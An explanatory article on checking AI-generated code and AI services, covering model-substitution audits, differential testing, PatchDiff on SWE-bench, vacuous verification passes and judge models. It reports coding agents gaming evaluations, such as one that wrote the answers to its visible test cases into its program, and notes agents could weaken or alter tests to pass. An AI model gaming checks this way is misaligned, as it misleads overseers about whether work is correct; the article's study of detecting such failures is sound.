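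For example, if two answers from the same service agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different services agree at 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the services behave identically, *D* should be close to zero. To see whether a value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and hidden watermarks. Power is the chance of flagging a service that really differs. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11. One differed from the reference about as much as a completely different model did.

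Honest providers also differ in their default instructions, temperatures and penalties for repeated words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the threshold to allow for such differences, then simulated a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected this in the main comparisons.

Mei and colleagues' method uses the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. It estimates a single temperature that fits the whole set of answers, since an honest change of settings tends to affect all of them. Then it counts the answers that remain unusual. With 200 requests, it flagged substitution of 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits.

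The method's results depended heavily on the substitute. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's platform, the method detected it at most 7% of the time on longer answers, even when a quarter of the requests went to the older version. Services using 4-bit weights also passed when the answers were short.

A shared seed makes deliberate evasion harder. Without one, a verifier can still measure how probable the provider's tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider running a 4-bit model can lower the temperature until this average matches the expected value. Detection based on the average then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

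| Method | What the verifier needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The same model, settings, hardware and software, with batch-invariant kernels | Slower, and other equipment may give different text |
| Token-DiFR | Model weights, prompt, settings and seed | Small changes take thousands of tokens to detect |
| Activation-DiFR | Model weights and fingerprints from the provider | Does not check how the provider chose the tokens |
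| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from both the service and a reference | Can miss partial substitution |
| API-TAIL | Model weights and a few hundred answers | Can miss a closely related model |

The first three methods and API-TAIL all require the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that statistical tests on closed models can only compare a service with its own earlier answers. This can reveal a change, but not which model was running at the start. A change also doesn't necessarily mean that the provider has switched models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) observes that ordinary maintenance can alter a service's behaviour while the provider still regards it as the same model.

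### Why a verified text can still be wrong

If the shop had enough output to confirm that the stated model wrote its refund function with the specified settings, a substituted model or a serious server fault would be an unlikely cause of the mistake. But the function would still ignore earlier refunds, and a server that repeats its output exactly would produce the same faulty function every time.

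A text that fails the check can also be correct, since a model with 4-bit weights can still write a correct function. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a set of programming problems, differences in the services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. To find the missing subtraction, the shop has to check what the function does.

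## What does comparing behaviour catch that passing tests miss?

An ordinary test compares a program's result with an answer someone wrote beforehand. The refund agent's tests, for example, contained no answer for a second refund. Differential testing instead runs two programs on the same inputs and treats any difference in output as a possible fault. Since nobody has to work out the right results in advance, a computer can try as many inputs as time allows.

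*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman used the method at the computer company DIGITAL to test compilers, which translate source code into programs that a machine can run. The system generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and compared what the compiled programs printed. It exposed new bugs every day, though most were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison.

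How much a comparison finds depends on the inputs. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, which rejects invalid text. McKeeman's team therefore wrote generators at seven levels of quality, the highest of which produced programs that compile, run and print the values of their variables. When two compilers gave different results, another tool cut pieces out of the test program for as long as the results still differed. This typically reduced 500 to 600 lines to a few, but often took 10,000 or more compilations.

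McKeeman also describes the method's main weakness, which is that two compilers can print different numbers and both be right, because the C standard leaves some results to the compiler. The system therefore reran suspicious programs with extra checks and discarded any that broke the standard's rules, for example by shifting a number by more bits than it has.

### Where the reference comes from

The simplest reference is the program before the change. If the old and new versions agree, the change has not altered the results for the inputs tried, which is what a developer wants when tidying up code or translating it into another language. But any mistakes the old version made on those inputs will also remain. A bug fix should change some results, because a refund function that agreed with the faulty one on every input would still be faulty.

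Even a translation that matches the original program on a few inputs can be wrong. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) had models translate scientific programs from CUDA, a system for programming NVIDIA graphics processors, into the more portable OpenMP. One program simulates neurons that must rest after firing before they can fire again. The translation left out the line that counts down the rest period, but its output still matched the original's on three sets of inputs from the program's developers, the largest of which simulated 500,000 neurons for 50 steps. The missing line presumably matters only for neurons that have already fired, so even a large simulation may not expose the fault if it runs for too few steps.

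A second reference is a solution that someone already trusts, such as the fix that a project's own developers wrote. Agreement means the candidate matches that solution on the inputs compared. This is stronger evidence than agreement with an unrepaired program, but such references mostly exist in benchmarks, because a shop that already had a trusted partial-refund function would not ask an agent to write one. The trusted solution also includes choices that the task didn't require, so a correct candidate may differ from it.

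A checker that has no old version or trusted solution can compare several attempts at the same task. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate programs by sampling repeatedly, keeping several of the most probable texts, or rewording the request in 18 ways. A fuzzer then alters inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of one chosen candidate's code. The system runs every candidate on these inputs, sorts the candidates into two groups by behaviour, and returns the member of the larger group that is closest to the others in it.

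This improved results for all four models in the experiments. Choosing a candidate requires no further model calls, and the whole method used about 4% of the input tokens of earlier methods. But agreement only shows that several attempts reflect the same interpretation of the task. Suppose five of eight refund functions apply the limit to each refund separately and three subtract earlier refunds. The system returns a faulty function because the five form the larger group. The minority may therefore be worth checking before it is discarded, since a split over repeated refunds shows that the request has two readings.

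### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used differential testing to check 877 patches (sets of code changes) from three agents. All the patches had already passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. The researchers first ran all the projects' other existing tests too, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. This check needs no new tests, only more computing time and some care to exclude unreliable tests and ones about code formatting.

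PatchDiff is a tool for finding differences in behaviour that no existing test covered. It runs the existing tests and records which functions call which. From these records it selects the functions that the tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either of the two patches being compared. If there are more than ten, it keeps the ten with the shortest path to the change.

For each selected function, a language model receives both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how an existing test reaches the changed lines. The model makes ten attempts to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. If an attempt does not distinguish the patches and contains tests that fail under both, the model gets up to two rounds to repair those tests so that they pass under the developers' patch.

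PatchDiff then drops tests that call functions other than the selected ones, since developers may have no particular expectations about how those other functions respond to unusual inputs. To remove flaky tests, it runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. It accepts a difference proposed by the model only if a test passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

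PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' versions, and 215 of those 260 had passed all the developers' tests. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model even then. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 of the patches. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these and the generators found none, but one generator produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40.

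One of the differences was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". This happened only with automatic evaluation switched off. In that mode, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, even for a real number.

The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches let the user create the point (1, 2), and both passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test used a point whose first coordinate was the imaginary number *i*. SymPy rejected the point under the developers' patch but accepted it under the agent's.

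Reading the two patches side by side did not show which was right, because that depended on two functions defined elsewhere in the library. The test shows the fault in one line, and maintainers can keep it to catch the same mistake in later patches.

### Why a difference is only a lead

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, using the problem description, the code and the test results.

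| Judgement | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 11 broke something that had worked, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made unrelated changes and 2 contained plain coding errors |
| Certainly right | 4 | In 2 cases the developers' patch had made an unrelated change, and in 2 the test used an input with no defined result |
| Undecided | 51 | The problem description did not say which behaviour was right |

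Of the 77 patches, 28.6% were certainly wrong, and half of those had passed every developer test. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that about 11% of all 877 patches were wrong. But so many of the 77 were undecided that the share of wrong patches among them could in principle be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

A typical undecided case concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving certain figures to a file caused a crash because one part, the canvas, could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas empty after reloading, which is a common way to handle this, while the developers' patch kept it available. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop, so the bug report gives no reason to prefer either behaviour.

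A reviewer who finds a difference should first ask whether the input can occur in normal use, and then whether the request determines the result. If it does, the difference is either intended or wrong. If the request allows both results, the difference is harmless as long as nothing else depends on which one the program returns. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call for separating an observed difference from a judgement about the requirement in this way. They also want evaluations to record uncertain cases as uncertain instead of forcing them into "right" or "wrong". For the refund function, the reviewer would take an uncertain case back to the shop.

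The kind of difference gives some guidance on where to look first. In 36 of the 77 patches, the agent and the developers had changed the same behaviour in different ways, and only four patches lacked a change that the developers had made. In another 21, the difference came from something that only the agent had changed. These additions caused 8 of the 22 certain faults. An extra safety check, for example, can reject input that the program used to accept.

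### How the benchmark looks in 2026

The PatchDiff figures describe an earlier generation of agents, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They had a model write tests for code that the developers' fix affects. They then generated plausible but wrong patches that passed these tests, and added more tests to reject them. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

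In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches omitted this conversion but passed the original tests, which used only passwords that were already text. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task with a different gap. The tests check the output of a function that makes text safe for web pages, but never run a second function, which processes links and depends on the first. A version that omits the necessary change to the second function therefore passes.

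Some of the 2,184 rejections may be false, because the new tests start from the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by having a model loosen tests that depended on details such as the wording of an error message. They also generated correct alternatives and loosened any test that rejected one.

The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. For example, one task describes a single problem in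 a SymPy function, but its tests cover three problems because the developers had fixed them all at once.

OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, for now. But Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of a 150-task sample from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

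### Separating real changes from noise

PatchDiff compares small pieces of code, whose results seldom vary between runs. A running service's output varies more, and a plain comparison will report every changed timestamp, random number or reordered list as a difference.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) identifies noise by also comparing the old version with itself. It sends every request to three copies of a service, two running the old code and one running the new code. Any difference between the two old copies must be noise, because their code is identical.

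Diffy counts how often each part of the response differs over all requests. If the two old copies disagree with each other on a part about as often as the old and new versions do, Diffy ignores the difference. Ignoring only the individual requests on which the old copies disagree would not be enough. If a response contains a value that is true or false at random, the old copies will match while the new one differs from both on a quarter of requests, and the tool would report a fault that does not exist.

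Suppose the shop checks its corrected refund function by replaying 1,000 recorded requests in a sandbox. Two copies of the old version differ on 12 requests, and the old and new versions differ on 52. Noise would explain about 12 of the 52, which leaves about 40. Both counts vary by chance, so the number of requests that the new version really handles differently could reasonably be between 25 and 55.

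The subtraction gives a number but does not identify the requests. Noise may affect different requests in each comparison, so the shop cannot simply cross off the original 12. A breakdown by field is more useful. For simplicity, each differing request here differs in only one field:

| Part of the response | Old against old | Old against new |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the items listed | 9 | 10 |
| Estimated time of payment | 3 | 4 |
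| Amount refunded | 0 | 38 |
| Total | 12 | 52 |

The first two fields differ about equally often in both comparisons, so those differences are probably noise. The amount never differed between the old copies, so all 38 changes to it need an explanation. In 31 of them, the new function refused, as intended, because the customer had asked for more than was left after earlier refunds. Four responses give the amount as "60" instead of "60.00", which is harmless unless another program relies on the decimals.

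In the other three, the new function refused a refund the customer was owed. It had subtracted an earlier refund that never reached the customer because the payment provider had declined it. In a list of differences, these three look just like the 31 intended changes, since all 34 show a payment turning into a refusal. A reviewer who checked a few and approved the rest as a group would probably miss them.

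Noise can also hide a real change. If new code reverses a random true-or-false value, its output will differ from the old code's half the time, just as often as two copies of the old code differ from each other. Fixing the clock and random seed during replay prevents much of this noise, which is better than subtracting it afterwards.

When a calculation rounds slightly differently on different machines, a comparison can allow a small tolerance. The neuron program in Ludwig and colleagues' study has a built-in check that accepts differences of up to 0.001. The right tolerance depends on what the numbers are for, since even a one-cent difference in a refund may be a fault.

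### Making a model demonstrate the difference it claims

A model can often read two programs and suggest where they differ, but it may be wrong. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests such suggestions. The system, first released in September 2025, checks translations from one programming language to another. It examines six aspects of the original and the translation, including the order of steps, error handling and the behaviour of outside libraries. An agent uses the resulting reports to write and run tests in both languages, which confirm or refute the suspected differences. Another agent reviews the evidence and gives the verdict.

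In one case, a Go program counted the characters in a string, while its Rust translation counted bytes. The two counts are the same for plain English text, and an existing checking tool had accepted the translation because its tests contained only such text. MatchFixAgent tried a one-character emoji that takes up four bytes, and the programs gave different answers.

The researchers compared MatchFixAgent with existing checks on 2,219 translated functions from 24 projects. Where both produced a verdict, the verdicts matched 72.8% of the time. Two of the researchers examined 145 of the disagreements and judged MatchFixAgent correct in 60.7% of them. That share varied greatly between sets of programs and was only 12.5% for the most complex set, which consisted of human translations into Rust.

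Thirty of its 57 wrong verdicts came from hallucination, where the model described the code incorrectly. Running tests should catch many such errors, but a model still gives the final verdict by weighing the reports and test results together. A stricter design, like PatchDiff's, would accept a claimed difference only with a test that anyone can rerun.

A test that runs can still support a wrong verdict. Seven of the wrong verdicts relied on inputs that cannot occur in normal use. One test, for example, started with a numbered list of sentences in a state that the program never creates. Another six verdicts treated harmless differences as faults. In one case, a C function returned a copy of a value and its Rust translation returned a read-only reference to the original, but the difference has no practical effect on the code that uses the value.

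Ibrahimzada and colleagues also checked 110 cases in which MatchFixAgent and the existing tools agreed, and found that both were wrong in four. In one, a Go function skipped any word missing from its list, but the Rust translation stopped with an error. Both checks accepted the translation because neither tested it with such a word.

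## When do replay and comparison pass a wrong result?

Replay and comparison reveal a fault only if the check runs an input that triggers it and covers the part of the result that the fault changes. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined how often published checks fail to do this. Many research groups use language models to translate programs from C, in which memory errors cause many security holes, into Rust, whose compiler prevents most of these errors. Each group checks its own translations and reports the share that pass as its success rate. Hassnain found 34 of these translation systems and re-tested the eleven that had released both the original C and their own Rust in a form that others can run.

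All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain counted 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and most of the others appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. Two systems, VERT and ACTOR, account for 74 of those 86, so the total is a poor guide to how often a typical check fails. The individual cases are more useful because they show how a check can fail.

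### How the re-test decided what counts as a fault

Hassnain treated the original C program's behaviour as correct, since the Rust translation is supposed to preserve it. Fixed scripts generated almost all the inputs, without a language model. For functions that take whole numbers, the scripts used the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbours, and values in between. For command-line programs, they combined options with various files, including empty, binary and very large ones. Hassnain ran both programs on each input and compared return values, printed output, exit codes and written files. Differences with the same cause in the Rust code counted as one defect.

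Like McKeeman, Hassnain excluded differences on inputs whose result the C standard does not define. A difference counted only if the C program passed tools that detect undefined operations and gave the same result under several compiler settings. Hassnain also excluded inputs that broke a documented condition of the original program. These and a few similar rules removed 15 of 180 candidate defects. Hassnain dropped another five that were hangs or build failures or had an unconfirmed cause.

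### Inputs that the check never tried

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that exposes the defect. In one example, a system called His2Trans translated a text-handling library. A function in the library appends a given number of characters to a text, but the translation ignores the number. When asked to append one character of "hello", the C program adds "h" and the Rust program adds the whole word. His2Trans had replaced the project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which called this function. The project's original test for the function fails on the Rust version.

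Running more tests doesn't reveal an error if none of them covers the case where it occurs. The paper on another system, Syzygy, reports that its Rust translation of a C compression program passed tests on a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. This range excludes the empty file, for which the C program writes a closing block and the Rust program writes nothing.

Some of the missed differences are minor. Of the 26 faulty translations that ACTOR's check accepted, 14 differed from the C program only in how they read numbers. For example, the C program accepts " 12" with a leading space, but the Rust translation rejects it. Whether this matters depends on where the program gets its input.

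### Comparisons that ignore part of the output

In three other cases, the check ran an input that exposed the error but compared only part of the result. One was a poker program translated by SACTOR, in which a placeholder function returned "true" for every card. SACTOR's test printed a failure message but ended with exit code 0, which normally means success. The check read only the exit code, so it passed the wrong result.

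Another was a translation of head, a standard tool that prints the beginning of a file. It lost 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. That test sent the output to a special file that accepts no data, then checked only the exit code and the error message. The third was a compression program that put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every output file. The normal decompression program rejects such files, but the check first ran them through a tool for recovering damaged files.

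Similar problems affected program repair before language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early benchmark for fixing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched program helped to judge its own tests. They also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which correcting the software that reads test logs changed the outcomes for 79 patches.

The shop would make this mistake if its test checked only that the refund function reported success. The function could then send any amount to the payment provider and still pass. It is safer to compare every output by default and record a reason for each one the check ignores.

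### Checks that pass without testing anything

*VERT* (2024) describes two ways to compare a translation with a reference version of the C program. A fuzzer tries many inputs, while a model checker called Kani tries to prove that the outputs agree for every possible input. Both methods rely on an assertion, a line of code that reports an error if the two outputs differ.

One of VERT's translations is meant to calculate hexagonal numbers. The *n*th hexagonal number is *n*(2*n* − 1), so the C program returns 15 for *n* = 3. The Rust program calculates *n*² and returns 9, yet VERT's records list it as having passed both checks. Hassnain found that Kani's test harness runs the Rust function on the fixed value 12, then gives the reference version a value of 0 or 1, and never reaches the assertion. This is probably because Kani follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, and the loop for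 12 is too long.

The harness needed a wider range of inputs as well as a reachable assertion. If both functions had received 0 or 1, they would have agreed, because *n*² and *n*(2*n* − 1) are equal for those values.

Kani never reached the assertion in any of the 90 passes that VERT recorded for this kind of check. The released fuzzer command also tests little, because it only replays saved inputs and just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with any. VERT's records don't show how the fuzzer was originally run, so the original check may have tested more.

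A pass is vacuous if the check never tested the property it was supposed to test. Suppose the shop writes a test to confirm that when an order has two refunds, they total no more than its price. If no order in the test data has two refunds, the test passes whatever the function does. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term to research on model checking and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes, but agent harnesses have no equivalent check.

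Formal proofs can be vacuous too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system using Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets stated conditions. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 solutions to small programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their result. For those programs, it had proved only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The example in the earlier system's prompt had no condition on its result, which may explain why the model wrote so few.

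Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. Another 3.4% stated a condition directly in the program, and Vempaty and colleagues note that some of these conditions may be meaningful.

A proof that refers to a specification can still prove too little. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, the condition "the result is not negative" allows 0 as the answer for 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to the specification, but on two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

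*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes how to detect some vacuous mathematical proofs by replacing the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the statement, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other and therefore imply anything. A formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted this check. The formal version had passed a review of whether it was faithful to the original, but two of its assumptions could not both be true.

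### A correct verdict on a different file

FLOURINE compares each Rust translation with the original C program by fuzzing. Hassnain tested 286 files that FLOURINE had released as successes and found defects in six. One defective function should combine four bytes into a single large number. Given the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C program returns 775,475,992, but the Rust program adds them and returns 337.

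FLOURINE's fuzzer had caught all six. Its logs list each as a first translation attempt that was not equivalent to the C code. The developers had released these first attempts instead of the later versions that passed, and the same mix-up affected 20 of the 286 files. A developer could prevent this by storing a hash of each accepted file and refusing to release any file whose hash differs.

A recorded pass can also be wrong even when it refers to the right file. A C2SaferRust translation of tail, a program that prints the end of a file, prints the last three lines when the user requests the last three bytes. The system's log records a pass for this translation, but it failed one of the system's own tests when Hassnain ran it again.

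FLOURINE's logs are also evidence in favour of comparison. Its fuzzer rejected every faulty file that Hassnain found. When Hassnain replayed 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded inputs, they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. So when these two checks ran an input that exposed a defect and compared the whole output, they correctly rejected the result.

### Planted errors as a test of the check

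When a check finds no faults, the work may be correct or the check may be unable to detect them. Planted errors, like the ones Chawla and Koul used to test Chronicle, help to distinguish these cases because the share caught measures how well the check detects faults. For example, the shop could take a correct refund function and remove the subtraction of earlier refunds. The agent's three original tests would still pass, showing that they cannot detect this fault. Planted errors also reveal the problem with a check like VERT's, because an assertion that the program never reaches cannot catch a wrong output.

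Only one of the 34 systems in Hassnain's survey had reported such a test. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) translate small programs that run inside the core of the Linux operating system in *Heimdall*. They check the translations with symbolic execution, which represents inputs as unknowns and works out how the outputs depend on them. To test the check, they changed single fields in compiled programs, confirmed that each change altered the program's behaviour, and then ran the check, which caught all 119 planted errors.

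Hassnain's re-test was much weaker for some systems. It planted errors by swapping operators or changing a constant by one, usually in translations that agreed with the C. These are the results for the eight systems with a reported catch rate:

| System | Translations with a defect | Planted errors that the re-test caught |
|---|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 1 of 1 | 91% |
| FLOURINE | 6 of 286 | 88%, for functions on plain numbers |
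| VERT | 48 of 305 | At least 78% for whole-number functions, 60% for the rest |
| AdaTrans | 9 of 100 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 5 of 34 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 2 of 8 | 53% |
| ACTOR | 36 of 149 | At least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | 3 of 4 | 20% |

The re-test found no defect in one of the four C2SaferRust programs, but this is weak evidence that the program has none, because the tests caught only 20% of the errors planted there. Most of the missed errors were in code that the inputs never ran. Finding few defects in FLOURINE's number functions is stronger evidence, because the same tests caught 88% of the errors planted in them. Since the tests miss some errors, the true number of defects across the eleven systems is probably higher than 160.

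The re-test has other limits. An AI assistant grouped the differences into defects and decided which to exclude. An author labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed on whether to count two cases. Hassnain also wrote some exclusion rules after seeing the cases they covered. Several of the systems date from 2024, so the results do not show how often current models make these mistakes.

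Planted errors are also only a substitute for real ones. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java functions with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests caught more planted errors also tended to catch more of the real bugs, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Among test suites from a single model, the relationship was weak. Planted errors were therefore useful for choosing a model, but much less useful for choosing between test suites from the same model.

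The method does not work if the program is already faulty. It keeps only tests that pass on the unaltered program, so it would discard any test that exposes the existing bug. In one case, a model that saw a faulty text comparison wrote a test that required the comparison's wrong answer. Such a test could still catch planted errors elsewhere in the function.

### Why inputs used for repair cannot measure success

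When a system shows a model the tests its program failed and lets it revise the program until they pass, passing those tests is no longer independent evidence that the program is correct. Suppose the shop tells its agent that two refunds of 60 euros on a 100-euro order should not both succeed. The agent could respond by refusing any second refund on an order. The reported case would pass, but a customer who had received 60 euros could no longer get the other 40.

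A better measure uses held-out inputs, which the repair process never saw. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model wrote tests for 449 software problems, and researchers compared them with the benchmark's hidden tests. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%.

The models then revised their patches using the generated tests. After revision, 251 of Claude's patches passed those tests, but 64 of the 251 failed the hidden tests, according to Wu and colleagues. This was a net gain of 22 passing patches, 8 of them correct by the hidden tests and 14 wrong. GPT-4o's total also rose by 22, with 9 correct and 13 wrong. Both models produced more correct patches after revision, but the improvement was smaller than the generated tests indicated.

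The gap can be far larger when there are few visible cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents. Eleven runs ended development with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on held-out ones. In one of the eleven, the coding agent had written the answers to its two visible cases into the program.

Few translation systems guard against this. Of the 25 systems in Hassnain's survey that run inputs during repair, only six have reported results on inputs not used in the repair, and two of those six have them for only part of their evaluation.

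### When the reference is wrong

All these comparisons rely on the reference being right. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust program followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C program. These count as defects because the C program was the reference, but a user might prefer the Rust version.

Dasu and colleagues treat a difference between a program and its translation as a sign that either may be wrong. Their system found nine bugs in real C programs, and the developers have since fixed eight. One of the programs, filetop, shows which files a computer is using. It copied 4,096 bytes for each file name, regardless of the name's length, and so exposed whatever was next to the name in the operating system's memory. A translation that copied only the name would be safer, and would differ from the original for that reason.

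Comparison can find such a bug only if the translation doesn't reproduce it. Dasu and colleagues planted one bug in each of 16 C programs, and their system reported 13. In the other three, the model's Rust version behaved the same as the faulty C program, so the comparison passed. One of these Rust versions had exactly the same kind of memory leak as the C program. Their system raised no false alarms on 18 correct programs.

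Matching outputs also don't show that a run had no harmful side effects. A tool can return a correctly redacted document while sending the original elsewhere, and a check of the returned document alone cannot detect this (Xu, Liang and colleagues, *SINGED*, 2026).

### An acceptance test fixed before the work

An acceptance test checks whether finished work is good enough to use. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents translate whole software projects, using acceptance tests that someone else wrote before the work began. The agents also write their own tests to help find mistakes, but these do not count towards acceptance, because an agent could make them pass by weakening them instead of fixing the program.

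Only one agent, the validator, runs the acceptance tests. The agents that write code are told how many tests passed and failed and get a diagnosis of each problem, but they don't see the tests. This makes it harder to write code that merely satisfies the tests, though error messages can still reveal expected values. For the final score, the researchers run the program against a clean copy of the tests, in case an agent has altered the originals.

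They also tried their tests on programs that should fail. For one set of projects, they ran the 63 tests on empty functions, and one passed. For another project, a network program that manages optical modules, they built a stand-in that wrote placeholder data. In an early version of the tests, the stand-in failed every test that depended on the program's behaviour. Both trials are easy ways to look for tests that pass whatever the program does.

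CodeMeepo's translation of the network program from Python to Rust passed all 105 acceptance tests, compared with 53 for the strongest alternative. These tests had also guided the repairs, so the result does not measure success on unseen inputs. The alternative systems could run the same tests, but most weren't designed to use the results systematically. Part of CodeMeepo's advantage may therefore come from fitting the tests more closely.

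Tests and code can be based on the same misreading of the request even when they are written separately. *ExecCritic* (2026) notes that this can happen with its own test-writing and repair agents.

Acceptance tests also cannot reveal that a feature is missing if none of them uses it. CodeMeepo therefore has another agent compare the original and translated programs part by part. In the network program, this agent found four missing behaviours that no acceptance test covered, including the command-line options, and CodeMeepo then added them. Habibi and colleagues treat the agent's report as fallible because the agent is a language model reading code.

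## What can a judge model tell about work it did not write?

A judge model only has to read the work, not run it or compare it with an older version, so it can assess things that no test can settle, such as the tone of a message to a customer. But its verdict is generated text too, so it can be wrong.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a judge model's verdicts could stand in for people's. The study collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. When GPT-4 and a person each preferred one of two answers, they chose the same one 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. People voted for the answer they preferred, so these figures measure shared taste more than correctness.

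### How to set up a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the original request, the work under review, instructions on what to look for and a fixed verdict format that ordinary software can read. In *Variation in Verification*, for example, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told their judges to identify any mistakes, explain their reasoning and finish with the label "Correct" or "Incorrect".

Many prompts also include a rubric, a list of criteria. The instruction for judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) lists six, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. A rubric can determine what a judge notices. If the question in the shop's rubric is "Does the code check the amount?", the faulty refund function will probably pass. The question "Can several refunds together exceed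 the price?" would direct the judge to the missing subtraction, but whoever writes that question has already thought of the mistake.

The judge can score one piece of work or choose between two. Choosing makes small differences easier to see, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight versions of a function need eight scores or 28 comparisons, and 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scores may shift, though, when the shop switches to another judge model. Deciding whether to release a change still requires a verdict on that change alone, because the better of two refund functions may be faulty.

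A reference answer can help a judge model grade much more accurately. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, misled by the answers in the prompt even on some problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but GPT-4 often repeated the mistake it had just read. The failures fell to three when the researchers had it solve each problem in a separate call and put that solution in the grading prompt. Konstantinou and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model wrote tests, which exposed more faults if the model had not seen the faulty program.

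### Order, length and a judge's own style

Zheng and colleagues also described biases that researchers have studied since, including sensitivity to the order of the answers. To measure this, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. Their remedy was to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

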